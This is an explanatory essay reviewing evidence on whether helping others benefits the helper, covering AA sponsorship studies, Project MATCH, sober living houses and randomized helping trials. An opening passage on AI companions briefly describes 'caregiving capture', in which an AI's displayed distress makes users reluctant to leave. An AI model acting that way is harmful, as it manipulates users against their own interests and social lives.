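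The trials offer less support for this case. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness-oriented AI companion felt less lonely and more connected to their university than those who didn't. The comparison group got no intervention, so a weekly call from another student might have done as much. In a 21-day trial, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games, and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Chatbot users who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with people, but they also had the strongest desire to connect socially, and the effects were self-reported. In the survey of American teenagers, 18% had practised social interactions with an AI companion, but that figure doesn't show whether the practice worked.

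De Freitas argues that people form attachments to AI companions, but concedes that the evidence is most tentative for the claim that companions provide a secure base, because researchers rarely compare the companions' benefits with those of other kinds of support.

Those who fear displacement can add that a good secure base lets people go. A parent watching from a bench is pleased when the child finds somebody to play with, whereas companion apps typically make money from engagement. Caregiving capture, in which an AI's show of distress makes users reluctant to leave, also works against exploring. Even without such tactics, comfort could encourage people to go out or make them feel they no longer need to. Asking users whether they feel more confident wouldn't show which is more common. Researchers would have to count how often people call, visit and answer others after weeks with a chatbot,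 and compare them with people who got their comfort somewhere else.

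## What studies of mutual aid groups show about people who give help

The displacement argument holds only if taking Ana's call would have done Joyce good. According to Pagano and colleagues, the first empirical support for a link between helping others in AA and staying sober came in 2004, although earlier surveys had found that sponsors tended to be sober. Most studies since then have been observational. Researchers ask people in treatment or in groups how much they help others, then check who is still sober months or years later. The helpers usually do better, but it is much harder to tell whether helping is the reason.

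### The helpers in Project MATCH

In Project MATCH, a large US trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,726 people with alcohol problems to one of three talking treatments. They didn't assign anyone to help others, but they did ask patients about their involvement in AA. In 2004, Maria Pagano and three co-authors used the answers to compare patients who were helping other alcoholics during the three months of treatment with those who weren't. Over the next 12 months, 40% of the helpers didn't drink, compared with 22% of the rest.

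The researchers counted patients as helpers if they were sponsoring someone in AA or had completed the Twelfth Step. Fewer than one in ten qualified, so the 40% figure comes from a small group. The definition leaves out patients whose only help was stacking chairs or talking to a newcomer. It is also unclear what counts as completing the Twelfth Step, which has several parts. One patient might answer yes because of a spiritual awakening, while another who helps every week might answer no because the step never ends.

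AA members usually don't sponsor anyone until they have been sober for about a year. A patient who was already sponsoring someone during a three-month treatment had probably been in AA before or moved through the programme unusually fast. The question about helping therefore also identifies people who had got further with AA than most.

The gap between helpers and other patients remained when Pagano and her co-authors allowed for the number of AA meetings each patient attended. So helpers didn't do better only because they went to more meetings, but they may have been more committed than other patients who attended just as many.

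A second analysis of Project MATCH, from 2009, followed patients after they started helping others. Of those who began at any point in the 15-month study, 94% continued, and their depression fell after they began. The high rate of continuing suggests that most people don't find helping so much of a chore that they soon quit, though those who would have may never have started. The fall in depression is harder to interpret, because heavy drinkers often become less depressed in the months after they stop. The useful comparison is with similar patients who stopped drinking over the same months and helped nobody.

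Pagano and colleagues also describe a longitudinal study of people with body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance. Among participants who were also dependent on alcohol, those who did more service were more likely to get sober and to recover from the disorder. The difference was large by social science standards. But severe body dysmorphic disorder can keep people indoors, away from anyone they could help, so some of the difference may be because the illness limited how much service they did.

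### How helpers could do better even if helping did nothing

Selection can produce a gap as large as the one in Project MATCH. Suppose 2,000 people leave treatment, and 690 of them are very keen to stop drinking. Half of the keen patients stay sober for a year, whether or not they help anyone. Only a tenth of the others do, again whether or not they help. Keen patients are also much more likely to become helpers. These numbers are invented, and in them helping has no effect on anybody:

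| | Helpers | Helpers who stay sober | Non-helpers | Non-helpers who stay sober |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen to stop | 150 | 75 (50%) | 540 | 270 (50%) |
| Less keen | 50 | 5 (10%) | 1,260 | 126 (10%) |
| Everyone | 200 | 80 (40%) | 1,800 | 396 (22%) |

The bottom row has the same 40% and 22% as Project MATCH. Helpers do better only because three-quarters of them are keen, compared with 30% of the non-helpers. Within each of the other rows, helpers and non-helpers do equally well, which shows that helping made no difference, but a researcher who didn't know who was keen would have only the bottom row.

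The example depends on a strong hidden trait, in which keen patients are five times as likely as the others to stay sober and nearly six times as likely to help. A trait that doubled a person's chance of staying sober and was twice as common among helpers could raise the helpers' rate from 22% to about 29% at most. To explain the whole gap, a trait about three times as common among helpers would also have to triple the chance of sobriety. Differences in age or income are unlikely to be linked that strongly to both helping and sobriety, but differences in how much somebody wants to stop drinking, or in how long they have already belonged to AA, could be.

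Pagano and colleagues write that no demographic or clinical characteristic has been shown to distinguish alcoholics who help others from those who don't, and they conclude that anybody in treatment can help. If the two groups were alike, selection bias would be less of a concern. But one of the larger studies of helping did find differences between them, and questionnaires measure age, education and past drinking far better than they measure determination.

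### Helping during treatment and involvement afterwards

In *12-Step Involvement and Peer Helping in Day Hospital and Residential Programs* (2008), Sarah Zemore and Lee Ann Kaskutas followed 733 people in treatment for alcohol or drug problems in three US metropolitan areas, 503 at day hospitals and 230 in residential programmes. They asked patients three times during the first eight weeks how much time they had spent in the past week sharing experiences with other patients, encouraging them and volunteering around the programme. These questions cover much more of ordinary helping than the Project MATCH questions, and patients can help in these ways in their first week. Women helped more than men, as did people with higher incomes and people with worse family and social problems. The finding about family and social problems goes against the idea that only those in the best shape help.

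The researchers then reached between 71% and 79% of the patients at six and 12 months and asked whether they had gone 30 days without alcohol or drugs. For each extra point on the helping scale, which ran from 0 to about 4.4, the odds of being sober were 1.22 times as high. Odds are the chance of being sober divided by the chance of not being sober, so one more point would move a patient with a 60% chance of sobriety to about 65%. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.03 to 1.44 times, so the benefit might be close to nothing.

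When Zemore and Kaskutas added each patient's involvement in twelve-step groups at six months, the figure for helping fell to 0.99, which is essentially no association. Their 2004 study with a third author, of 279 people seeking treatment, found the same pattern. Patients who helped more were more likely to be abstinent six months later, but helping no longer predicted abstinence once the analysis accounted for involvement in twelve-step groups.

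Zemore and Kaskutas think that helping during treatment prepares people to give and receive help in a twelve-step group, so they take part more afterwards and stay sober as a result. Another possibility is that people who are more inclined to join in help more during treatment, go to more meetings afterwards and drink less, and that the helping itself has no effect. Both explanations would produce the same statistical result.

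The study gives slight support to the idea that helping itself increases later involvement. Patients who helped more during treatment were more involved in twelve-step groups at six and 12 months, even after the researchers controlled for initial involvement and the severity of psychiatric problems. Zemore and Kaskutas accept that unmeasured traits could still explain the link.

The 0.99 also probably understates the effect of helping, because the measure of involvement includes some helping. Its items cover attending meetings, having a sponsor and reading the literature, but also sponsoring someone and doing service. Adjusting for involvement at six months therefore removes the effect of any help the person was giving by then. The odds of sobriety were nearly 18 times as high for a fully involved person as for someone with no involvement, but the researchers measured both involvement and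 sobriety at six months. People who start drinking again often stop going to meetings, so part of that association must come from drinking keeping people away.

Comparing the two kinds of programme gives a rough check on whether helping others aids sobriety. Residential patients did far more helping than day hospital patients, since they lived together and the staff encouraged it. Yet only slightly more of them were sober, at 72% compared with 67% at six months and 66% compared with 61% at 12 months. Differences of that size could easily be chance. This is only weak evidence against the helper therapy principle, because the study could hardly have detected a benefit as small as the one it estimated. If each extra point of helping really multiplied the odds of sobriety by 1.22, the extra helping in the residential programmes would raise sobriety by only three or four percentage points. Residential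 patients also stayed in treatment more than three times as long, so any difference might have come from that.

### Being a sponsor and having one

Sponsorship lets researchers compare giving help with receiving it, because many members have a sponsor and some also sponsor others. Crape and colleagues (2002) studied about 500 current and former injecting drug users in Baltimore, some of whom belonged to AA or Narcotics Anonymous. Being a sponsor was associated with better sustained abstinence over a year, even after the researchers adjusted for meeting attendance, but having a sponsor was not. Sponsors had nearly seven times the odds of abstinence at the first interview and about three times the odds a year later.

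This is close to what Riessman would have predicted, but selection could also explain it. Anyone can ask for a sponsor on their first day, including people who will soon relapse, while sponsors normally need months or years of abstinence before they take on the role. The sevenfold difference at the first interview shows that the sponsors were already far ahead when the study began.

Newcomers also do some of the selecting. *An Exploration of the Psycho-Social Benefits of Providing Sponsorship and Supporting Others*, which draws on interviews with 36 sponsors in the north of England, reports that members don't offer to sponsor anyone. The newcomer has to ask, and tends to choose somebody who looks well and gets on with people. Anne, who had been in AA for two years, said being asked was "like a badge of honour" and a sign that she was doing something right. Being asked may well have helped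 her, but choosing sponsors this way means that being one also reflects other members' opinion of how somebody's recovery is going.

Retrospective surveys make the problem worse. *Alcoholism Treatment in the United States*, an older review, reports a long-term follow-up in which 91% of sponsors described their recovery as complete or stable, but it cautions that people who take part in AA may be more motivated to begin with. The English researchers cite longitudinal studies in which 90% of people who reached five to seven years of abstinence had been a sponsor at some point. That is the share of long-abstinent people who had sponsored, so it does not show how likely sponsors are to stay abstinent. Neither figure shows how the sponsors would have done if nobody had asked them to sponsor.

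Surveys that ask only about current sponsors also miss people who relapse, because a sponsor who starts drinking will usually stop sponsoring. The English interviews have the same limit, since participants had to have been drug-free for at least six months. The sponsors described in detail how the role helped them. Several learned ways to stay off drugs from the people they sponsored, and one said he learned what not to do by watching others go wrong. Sponsors who had worn themselves out and relapsed might have described the role differently.

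### Ten years after treatment

*The 10-year Course of Alcoholics Anonymous Participation and Long-term Outcomes* (Pagano, White and colleagues, 2013) followed 226 outpatients from one Project MATCH site. The researchers recorded drinking, helping, step-work and meeting attendance at the start, at the end of the three-month treatment, and one, three and ten years after it. Helping and meeting attendance were each associated with less drinking, even after the researchers controlled for patients' starting characteristics and for other factors that changed over time. Patients who helped more also became more interested in other people.

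This is better evidence than a single comparison at one year because repeated interviews let the analysis include people who started helping late or stopped. The association with helping also held up alongside the association with meetings, which suggests that helping is not just a measure of attendance. But helping is hard to separate from other participation because, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Study shows Alcoholics Anonymous participation promotes long term recovery*, the helpers also did more step-work and went to more meetings over the long term.

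The number of people behind the ten-year result is less clear. *Helping Others Live Sober* (2012), an article from IRETA, an addiction training institute in Pittsburgh, reports ten-year data from 148 people. If only those people remained at the end, the researchers had lost about a third of the 226. People who are drinking heavily are often the hardest to find after ten years, and losing them would distort the result if many of them had once been helpers.

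Pagano and other colleagues also interviewed alcoholics with 20 or more years of sobriety about their past, and found that the help they gave had increased steadily over those two decades. That fits AA's view of service as a lifelong habit. But everyone interviewed had stayed sober, so the study can't show how common it was for people to help just as much and later relapse.

### Counting help in GROW meetings

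The studies so far all relied on people's own reports of how much they helped, and people who want to look like good members may exaggerate. Roberts and colleagues (1999) avoided this problem in a study of GROW, a mutual aid organisation that began in Australia and serves people with serious mental illness. Observers sat in on meetings and recorded what members did for one another, such as giving advice or support. The researchers then compared those records with changes in members' psychological and social adjustment between two assessments.

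Members of GROW groups who gave more help in meetings improved more. The total amount of help members received did not predict improvement, although some kinds did, such as being shown a different way to see a problem. These results support distinguishing between giving and receiving help, which is the distinction that matters most for chatbots. If people had improved mainly because others listened to and comforted them, the amount of help they received should have been the better predictor.

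Observers can record who gives advice, but not why that person feels able to give it. A member whose illness is easing may find it easier to follow the conversation and think of something useful to say. Adjusting for members' health at the first assessment accounts for those who started out healthier, but not for those who were already getting better when the observers arrived.

Other studies of mutual aid groups found similar results, though some did not measure help itself. Zemore and Kaskutas cite a study by Magura and colleagues of 310 members of Double Trouble in Recovery, a twelve-step group for people with both an addiction and a mental illness. Members with more positive attitudes to helping were more likely to be abstinent a year later, but those attitudes may mostly reflect how members felt about the group. Zemore and Kaskutas also cite studies of mixed self-help groups in the United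 States and Israel, in which members who helped more reported benefits such as higher wellbeing and self-esteem.

### Sober living houses

Recent work has moved to places where people in recovery live together, such as sober living houses, whose residents pay rent and agree not to drink or use drugs. The houses don't provide treatment, but residents share the work of running them, and most houses push residents towards twelve-step meetings. *Recovery support services as part of the continuum of care* reports on nearly 300 people who entered 20 such houses and were followed for 18 months. Homelessness among them fell from 16% to 4%. This is evidence about the housing, but it doesn't show which residents helped others.

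The Recovery Research Institute's *Does helping others benefit the helper?* describes a 2025 study in which Zemore and colleagues interviewed 205 new residents of sober living houses in Los Angeles County, and again after one, two, three and six months. All the residents had had an alcohol use disorder in the past year. At each interview, they reported how often in the past 30 days they had given help to, and received help from, their housemates, people at twelve-step meetings, and family and friends. The researchers then tested whether help reported at one interview predicted drinking at the next.

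| Type of help | Any drinking | Drinking days, among those who drank | Alcohol-related problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given to housemates | Less likely | No clear link | No clear link |
| Given to people at twelve-step meetings | Less likely | No clear link | No clear link |
| Given to family and friends | Less likely | Fewer | No clear link |
| Received from housemates | No clear link | No clear link | Less likely |
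| Received from people at twelve-step meetings | Less likely | No clear link | Less likely |
| Received from family and friends | Less likely | No clear link | No clear link |

Giving help predicted abstinence more consistently than receiving it did, but only receiving help predicted avoiding alcohol-related problems. Helping relatives and friends was also associated with less drinking, and with fewer drinking days among those who drank. If that link is causal, people don't need a mutual aid group to get the benefit, and they may not need to share a problem with the person they help.

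The order of events guards against one kind of selection, because a resident's drinking in March can't have caused the help they gave in February. The researchers also allowed for income, psychiatric problems, drinking at the start, time in the house and attendance at twelve-step meetings. But a resident who is losing heart might stop cooking for the others and stop calling home, then drink three weeks later, and the data would show low helping followed by drinking. House rules add to the problem, because managers commonly evict residents who relapse, which cuts them off from the housemates they might have helped.

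The researchers tested each type of help in a separate model, so they can't say whether giving help has any effect that receiving it doesn't. Residents of a shared house who give more help also tend to receive more, so the estimated effect of giving will include some of the effect of receiving if the model leaves receiving out. Putting both in one model would help, though 205 people may be too few to separate their effects.

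The Alcohol Research Group, the California centre where Zemore and Kaskutas did their earlier research, has since looked at how helping in these houses might work. In September, DB Recovery Resources' *How you help matters* (2026) drew attention to the group's paper on social context and peer helping among residents.

### Why better evidence for AA doesn't settle the question

The evidence that AA works is now much stronger than the evidence on the effects of helping others. A 2020 Cochrane review by John Kelly, Keith Humphreys and Marica Ferri covered 27 studies with 10,565 participants. Cochrane reviews are systematic reviews that follow strict rules for finding and grading studies. Many of the 27 studies tested twelve-step facilitation, in which a professional teaches patients about the steps and encourages them to go to meetings. In the trials that followed a standard manual, about 42%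 of patients in twelve-step facilitation were continuously abstinent at 12 months, compared with about 35% of those in other established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

The researchers in those trials assigned patients at random, so keen patients should have ended up in both groups in about equal numbers, and selection can't explain the seven-point gap. Studies without random assignment are easier to misread. The Japanese study *Self-help group participation, avoidance of nonalcoholic beer, and nonsmoking* followed alcohol-dependent men after they left hospital. Those who attended self-help groups were less likely to relapse, as were those who didn't smoke and those who avoided alcohol-free beer. Each of these could help by itself, but each could also be a sign that a man is serious about stopping drinking.

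A trial of twelve-step facilitation tests the encouragement, though, and not attendance. Some patients go to AA without any encouragement, and some never go despite it. Humphreys, Blodgett and Wagner (2014) dealt with this by using the random assignment as what economists call an instrumental variable. The method works like this:

1. Compare how many meetings the two groups attended. Chance decided who got the encouragement, so the difference between the groups has nothing to do with how keen people were.
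2. Compare how much the two groups drank.
3. Divide the second difference by the first. If the encouraged group went to 20 more meetings and had ten more sober days, each extra meeting was worth half a day.

The result applies to people who went to more meetings because they were encouraged to, and it assumes that the encouragement affected their drinking only by increasing their attendance. Humphreys and colleagues applied the method to six datasets from five trials. In five of the six, extra attendance led to more days of abstinence at three and 15 months. In the sixth, where patients were already going to many meetings, extra attendance made no difference.

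Going to AA does help many people, and the benefit isn't just due to who chooses to go. But patients who went to more meetings both got more help and had more chances to give it. Because the random assignment changed both at once, researchers can't tell how much of the benefit came from each. They would need a study that assigned people to give help.

Based on the Project MATCH figures, the most demanding kinds of help probably account for little of AA's benefit in the first year. If one patient in ten sponsors somebody or does Twelfth Step work, and helping causes the whole 18-point gap between helpers and others, then helping raises the entire group's sobriety rate by less than two points. The gap in the Cochrane review was seven points. Either the smaller acts of help that Project MATCH didn't count produce much of the benefit, or most of what a newcomer gets from AA in the first year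 comes from the people who help them.

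## What happens when people are assigned to help others

Researchers can rule out selection by deciding at random who helps. Few have done this with people who are ill or lonely, and their results conflict. In the most direct test of Riessman's principle, members of a support group did worse when researchers prompted them to help.

### Prompting breast cancer patients to help one another

For *Comparing Standard Versus Prosocial Internet Support Groups for Patients With Breast Cancer* (2014), Lepore, Buzaglo and colleagues recruited 184 women through a state cancer registry. All had been diagnosed with early-stage breast cancer within the past three years and scored above normal for depression or anxiety. The researchers randomly assigned them to 12 online support groups of 14 to 17 members, six standard and six designed to encourage helping. Each group had six weekly 90-minute chats with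 a professional facilitator, on subjects such as fatigue, body image and fear of recurrence. Members could also use a discussion board at any time.

In the standard groups, facilitators encouraged women to talk about themselves. The trial's protocol, *Standard versus prosocial online support groups for distressed breast cancer survivors* (Lepore, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2011), includes the sample prompt "Tell us more about the pain in your arm" and an instruction that these facilitators not encourage people to help others. Women in the prosocial groups received tips on noticing when someone needed support. Before each chat, they prepared a sentence or two on how their experience might help someone else. They also wrote a post to help the others and sent friends e-cards about mammograms. Their facilitators pointed out requests for help and praised women who responded.

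The prompting did change how the women behaved. Those in the prosocial groups wrote an average of 74 supportive posts each, compared with 62 in the standard groups. They used "I" and "me" less, "you" more, and fewer words for negative emotions. But a month after the groups ended, they had more symptoms than the women in the standard groups. These are the average scores, on scales from 0 to 21 where higher is worse:

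| | Standard groups, before | Standard groups, after | Prosocial groups, before | Prosocial groups, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 7.2 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Anxiety | 10.1 | 7.8 | 10.7 | 9.2 |

After Lepore and colleagues adjusted for starting scores and for how much support the women felt they had in their lives, the prosocial groups scored 1.11 points higher on depression and 1.28 points higher on anxiety, or about 0.3 and 0.4 of a standard deviation. Each true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than two points.

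The average woman in the prosocial groups still improved, but by less. Nobody knows how much either kind of group helped, because the trial had no untreated group and some women would have recovered anyway.

The trial also did not compare helping with not helping. Women in the standard groups wrote 62 supportive posts each without prompting, so the researchers tested the effect of a fifth more help among people who were already giving plenty. Somebody who confides in a chatbot and drifts away from friends may end up giving hardly any help, and this trial can't show how that would affect them.

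Lepore and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on helping made women worry about burdening the others, so they kept their own fears to themselves and didn't get the support they needed. The drop in negative words fits this explanation, but women who spent more of their time writing about other people's problems would probably have used fewer such words anyway. The women don't seem to have noticed a lack of support, since both sets of groups rated the helpfulness of the support they received at about 4 out of 5.

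Differences in the facilitators' skill could also explain the result. Two facilitators ran all the standard groups and a different two ran all the prosocial ones. If the first pair were better at drawing people out, their groups would have done better regardless of the instructions. The researchers checked the transcripts and found that both pairs followed their instructions closely, but the pairs could still have differed in skill.

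The protocol also included measures of the women's self-esteem, sense of belonging and sense of purpose, which Riessman and Routledge would expect helping to improve. But the 2014 article reports only depression and anxiety. Prompting therefore looks like a poor treatment for distress in a group whose members already help one another. The women may still have gained something from helping that a symptom questionnaire doesn't measure.

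### Writing for patients who come later

Christine Rini and her colleagues tried a way of helping that makes fewer demands. They worked with people who had had a stem cell transplant, a harsh treatment for blood cancers that can leave patients tired and distressed for years. Rini, Austin and colleagues (2013), in *Harnessing Benefits of Helping Others*, randomly assigned 315 people who had had their transplants between nine months and three years earlier to one of four writing tasks. Everyone wrote at home for about 20 minutes a week over four weeks:

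| Group | Weeks 1 to 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive helping | Private writing about their deepest thoughts and feelings | Their story, with advice, for people about to have a transplant |
| Helping only | Their story, for people about to have a transplant | The same |
| Expressive writing only | Private writing about their deepest thoughts and feelings | The same |
| Neutral writing | The facts of their treatment | The facts of their past week |

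Three months later, the four groups were equally distressed on average. But among the 98 participants who started with the most problems, expressive helping seemed to work. Those who did it were less distressed than those who did helping only or neutral writing, by more than a third of a standard deviation. They also had fewer physical symptoms than any other group, by more than half a standard deviation. The 217 people with milder problems did about equally well whatever they wrote.

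Writing only to help others had no benefit. People in the helping-only group spent four sessions writing for future patients, yet gained less than the expressive helping group, who spent only one. The helping-only group also thought more about how a reader would react. Rini and colleagues suggest that they may have needed to make sense of their own experience before they could benefit from sharing it. Lepore and colleagues explained their result similarly, suggesting that people in distress first need a chance to express their own troubles.

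But the 98 people were split into four groups, so each started with about 25, and some dropped out. A few people who happened to be doing well could produce a difference that size.

Rini, Luta and colleagues, in *Effects of expressive helping writing during stem cell transplant* (2024), tried expressive helping again with 366 patients, who started writing before their transplant and finished four weeks after leaving hospital. The researchers compared them with patients who did neutral writing and followed both groups for a year. They found no effect on symptoms, distress, fatigue or quality of life, and no subgroup that benefited.

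Rini and her co-authors think the timing was wrong, and they still recommend expressive helping for people whose symptoms persist at least nine months after a transplant. They may be right about the timing, because someone in the middle of a gruelling treatment may have little insight to pass on yet. The earlier benefit may also have been a fluke. Testing these explanations would take a large trial of people well past their transplant, with the helping-only group that the second trial left out.

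Both trials also tested a limited kind of helping, in which the writers never met their readers or learned whether their stories had been useful. Some people in the first trial asked the researchers for help finding ways to support other patients one to one, which suggests that writing for an anonymous reader hadn't given them all they wanted.

### Lonely people who phoned other lonely people

The strongest evidence that giving help benefits the giver comes from a trial in Hong Kong. Between May 2021 and October 2022, during the pandemic, researchers recruited 375 lonely people aged 50 to 70 who had no job and had done little or no formal volunteering in the past year. *The effects of volunteering on loneliness among lonely older adults* (2025) reports that all of them agreed to volunteer for at least two hours a week for six months. The researchers then randomly assigned 185 to phone older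 people who were lonely, poor and living alone. The other 190 attended a programme that combined advice on staying healthy after retirement with social gatherings, according to *Study protocol of the 'HEAL-HOA' dual randomized controlled trial*.

The volunteers trained for six weeks in groups of four to six. They learned to give one of three kinds of call: teaching mindfulness, encouraging people to plan worthwhile activities, or befriending them. *Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation Among Low-Income Older Adults During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which covers the people they phoned, reports that each person got eight half-hour calls, two a week, and that each volunteer looked after one to ten people.

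Six months after training began, the volunteers' loneliness had fallen more than the comparison group's. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations on one questionnaire and 0.70 on another, which are medium to large effects. *Prosocial Engagement Reduces Loneliness Among Older Adults* (Jiang, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) also reports that volunteers had more social contact and were more satisfied with their lives. *Older Volunteers Delivering Loneliness Interventions Found to Be Less Lonely Themselves* (Psychiatric News, 2023) also reports less stress and fewer depressive symptoms.

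This trial resembles what a sponsor does more closely than the cancer trials do. A lonely person phones another lonely person, hears how they are, and calls again a few days later. It also tests a larger change, because these volunteers had given little organised help before, whereas the breast cancer patients would have helped one another anyway.

The calls may not explain the whole benefit, though. Volunteers also trained for 12 hours in small groups, where they could make friends, and some learned techniques they could use on themselves. Company alone is a less likely explanation, because comparison participants had company at the social gatherings. But comparison participants had signed up to volunteer and learned about healthy ageing instead, so some may have been disappointed. Since everyone knew their group and rated their own loneliness, disappointment in one group or pride in the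 other could have widened the gap.

The report on the recipients counts only 148 trained volunteers, so some of the people assigned to volunteer may never have phoned anybody. The researchers analysed everyone by assigned group, which protects against selection bias but would make the effect of the calls look smaller than it was if some volunteers never made any.

Most of the benefits were gone by 12 months. People still volunteering for more than two hours a week were less lonely than those who had stopped, but by then people were choosing whether to continue, and the loneliest may have been the most likely to stop.

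### Two studies that did not assign anyone to help

Two other studies grew out of randomized trials, but neither randomly assigned who would help others, so they are not randomized trials of the helper therapy principle.

*Teaching coping skills enhances quality of life more than peer support* (Schwartz, 1999) randomly assigned 64 patients with multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system, to a group that taught coping skills and 68 to receive phone calls from a trained supporter who also had the disease. Over two years, the coping skills group improved in several aspects of wellbeing, while the people who received calls did not. Patients with mood problems, however, tended to do better with the calls.

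In *Helping others helps oneself*, Schwartz and Sendor (1999) then looked at the people who had made the calls. Their confidence, self-esteem and depression had improved markedly, and more than those of the patients they supported. In a focus group three years after the trial, they described dramatic changes in how they saw themselves and related to others.

The result is encouraging and appears to support Riessman's stronger claim that the helper gains more than the person helped. But the supporters worked for the study, and the researchers had not assigned them to the role at random. People who take on such a job may be unusually ready to change. There also seem to have been very few supporters. Preaching Today's *MS Patients Helped Most by Helping Others*, a summary written for use in sermons, puts the number at five. And since the patients who received calls gained so little, the supporters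 did not have to improve much to gain more.

Schwartz and Sendor propose that helping caused a response shift, meaning a change in the standards by which supporters judged their lives. Someone who talks every month to people with the same illness might start to rate her own health higher even though it hasn't changed. That could benefit her, but it makes before-and-after scores hard to interpret, because she is no longer using the same standards.

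The second study used Panoply, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where people wrote about stressful experiences and replied to each other's posts. Before replying, users learned to offer sympathy, point out distorted thinking, or suggest a different way of looking at the problem (reappraisal). In *Efficacy of a Web-Based, Crowdsourced Peer-To-Peer Cognitive Reappraisal Platform for Depression*, Morris, Schueller and Picard (2015) randomly assigned people aged 18 to 35 to Panoply or to a similar website where they wrote about their problems and nobody replied. After three weeks, 84 Panoply users and 82 of the others remained. Depression fell in both groups, and the difference between the groups was not significant, although Panoply did more for people who started with more symptoms.

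*Helping Others Regulate Emotion Predicts Increased Regulation of One's Own Emotions* (Doré, Morris and colleagues, 2017) examined which of the 84 Panoply users had benefited most. On average, they had posted about three problems of their own and helped others 18 times. Those who helped more, relative to how much they posted about themselves, became less depressed, partly because they had started to use reappraisal more in their own lives. Posting more problems made no clear difference. People who used more words like "you" in their replies also came to use reappraisal more, and their recipients were more likely to thank them.

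Riessman's idea of self-persuasion would predict this. Helpers and non-helpers started out equally depressed, so the helpers weren't simply healthier to begin with. But users decided how much to help, and the researchers measured helping and mood over the same three weeks. A user whose mood lifted in the first week may have had more energy for other people in the second. Doré and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call for experiments that vary how much opportunity people get to help.

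People randomly assigned to Panoply in the original trial got training in reappraisal, replies from others and the chance to reply. The researchers paid workers 10 to 14 cents each to write many of those replies, so that answers would come quickly while the site had few users. Even if Panoply had clearly worked better than the other website, the trial could not have shown whether giving help was the reason.

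### Advice and acts of kindness

Assigning people to help is easier outside illness, and researchers have done it with far more people. *A large-scale field experiment shows giving advice improves academic outcomes* (Eskreis-Winkler, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) involved 1,982 students at seven American high schools. The researchers asked a randomly chosen half to spend about eight minutes advising younger students on where and how to study, and to write an encouraging letter to an anonymous younger student who was "hoping to do better in school". The others gave no advice.

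Over the next quarter, the advisers' grades were about one point higher in maths and in the subject they most wanted to improve. These effects were small, 0.10 and 0.12 of a standard deviation, but the advisers had spent only eight minutes helping. The grades came from school records, whereas most outcomes in this field are self-reported. In the following quarter the estimates were still positive, but neither was large enough to rule out chance.

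The researchers think giving advice raised the students' confidence. The University of Chicago's *Giving advice may increase motivation and confidence, research finds* reports that in earlier experiments, which two of the researchers ran with Ayelet Fishbach, people struggling with motivation gained more from giving advice than from getting it, although most expected the reverse. But the comparison students in the school experiment did nothing similar in those eight minutes, so thinking carefully about how to study may have been enough to help the advice-givers, whoever the advice was for.

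Either way, being needed can't have played much part, because the students never met the person they were advising or found out whether anyone had followed their suggestions. Riessman's idea that people learn from their own advice can explain the result, but Routledge's idea that people thrive on being relied upon can't.

There is more research on acts of kindness. *Happy to Help?* (Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues, 2018) combined 27 experiments, with 4,045 participants in total, in which people performed kind acts or spent money on others. On average, this raised the giver's wellbeing by 0.28 of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. Most of these experiments were brief, and their participants were not seeking help for anything.

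Correlational studies find a similarly modest link. In *Rewards of Kindness?* (2020), Bryant Hui and colleagues combined 201 samples with nearly 200,000 people and found a correlation of 0.13 between helping others and wellbeing. If that link were entirely causal, helping would account for less than 2% of the differences in wellbeing between people. The link was stronger for informal help, such as helping a neighbour, than for formal volunteering. That is mildly reassuring for people without a mutual aid group, since most help between friends is informal.

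In *Healing through Helping*, David Cregg and Jennifer Cheavens randomly assigned 122 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety to one of three activities for five weeks. One group performed three acts of kindness a day on two days a week, another planned social activities on two days a week, and the third practised reappraising their negative thoughts by recording them. All three groups became less depressed and anxious, but the group that performed acts of kindness felt more connected to other people than the other two did.

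The social activities group also spent time with others, so if kindness helped only by getting people out of the house, planning a lunch with a friend should have helped as much. But like the breast cancer trial, this one had no untreated group, so the improvement in symptoms may partly be recovery that people who join a study at a bad time would have made anyway.

The breast cancer patients and the Ohio participants were all distressed and all told to help others, but only the Ohio participants did well compared with the alternatives. One difference is that the Ohio participants could choose whom to help and how, and could help people who weren't ill. The patients were asked to comfort others who were frightened of the same disease, when they might otherwise have talked about their own fear.

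### When giving help does the giver good

Nobody has run a trial that varied all the conditions under which people help, so the best available evidence comes from comparing experiments that differed in many ways at once:

| People assigned to help | Recruited as helpers | Room for their own troubles | Could see the effect | Result for the helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer patients in online groups | No | Yes, but in front of the people they were helping | Yes | More symptoms than in standard groups |
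| Transplant survivors who wrote only for others | No | No | No | No benefit |
| Transplant survivors who wrote privately first | No | Yes, in private | No | Benefit only for those with the most problems |
| Transplant patients who wrote privately first, during treatment | No | Yes, in private | No | No benefit |
| Lonely adults who phoned others | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Less lonely at six months |
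| School students who gave advice | No | Not applicable | No | Slightly better grades |

Of the conditions under which helping benefits the helper, choice has the best experimental support. In *When Helping Helps* (2010), Netta Weinstein and Richard Ryan let some participants decide how much money to give another person and set the amount for the rest. Participants who chose the amount felt better when they gave more, but those who had no say did not.

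Random assignment addresses selection bias, but it also removes some of the choice that may make helping worthwhile. If so, experiments will understate the benefit of freely chosen help, while observational studies overstate it. As a reasonable compromise, the Hong Kong researchers recruited only people who were willing to volunteer and then randomized them, so everyone who helped had wanted to. Their result is weak evidence about people who would rather not help.

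For people who are ill or distressed, room for their own needs may matter as much. The breast cancer trial and the first transplant trial both suggest this, though the breast cancer evidence relies on the researchers' interpretation and the transplant evidence on a small subgroup. AA meetings provide this room because members talk about their own troubles as well as listening to other people's. The women with breast cancer could also talk about themselves, but their facilitators praised them for attending to other people.

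Helpers also seem to benefit more when they have evidence that their help worked. In *Making a Difference Matters* (2013), Lara Aknin and colleagues gave people a chance to donate to one of two charities. People who gave more were happier if the charity told them their money would buy a bed net to protect someone from malaria, but not if the charity had a broader purpose. Seeing an effect can't be essential for every kind of benefit, though, because the students' grades rose without it. It also wasn't enough for the breast cancer patients, who could read the replies to their posts.

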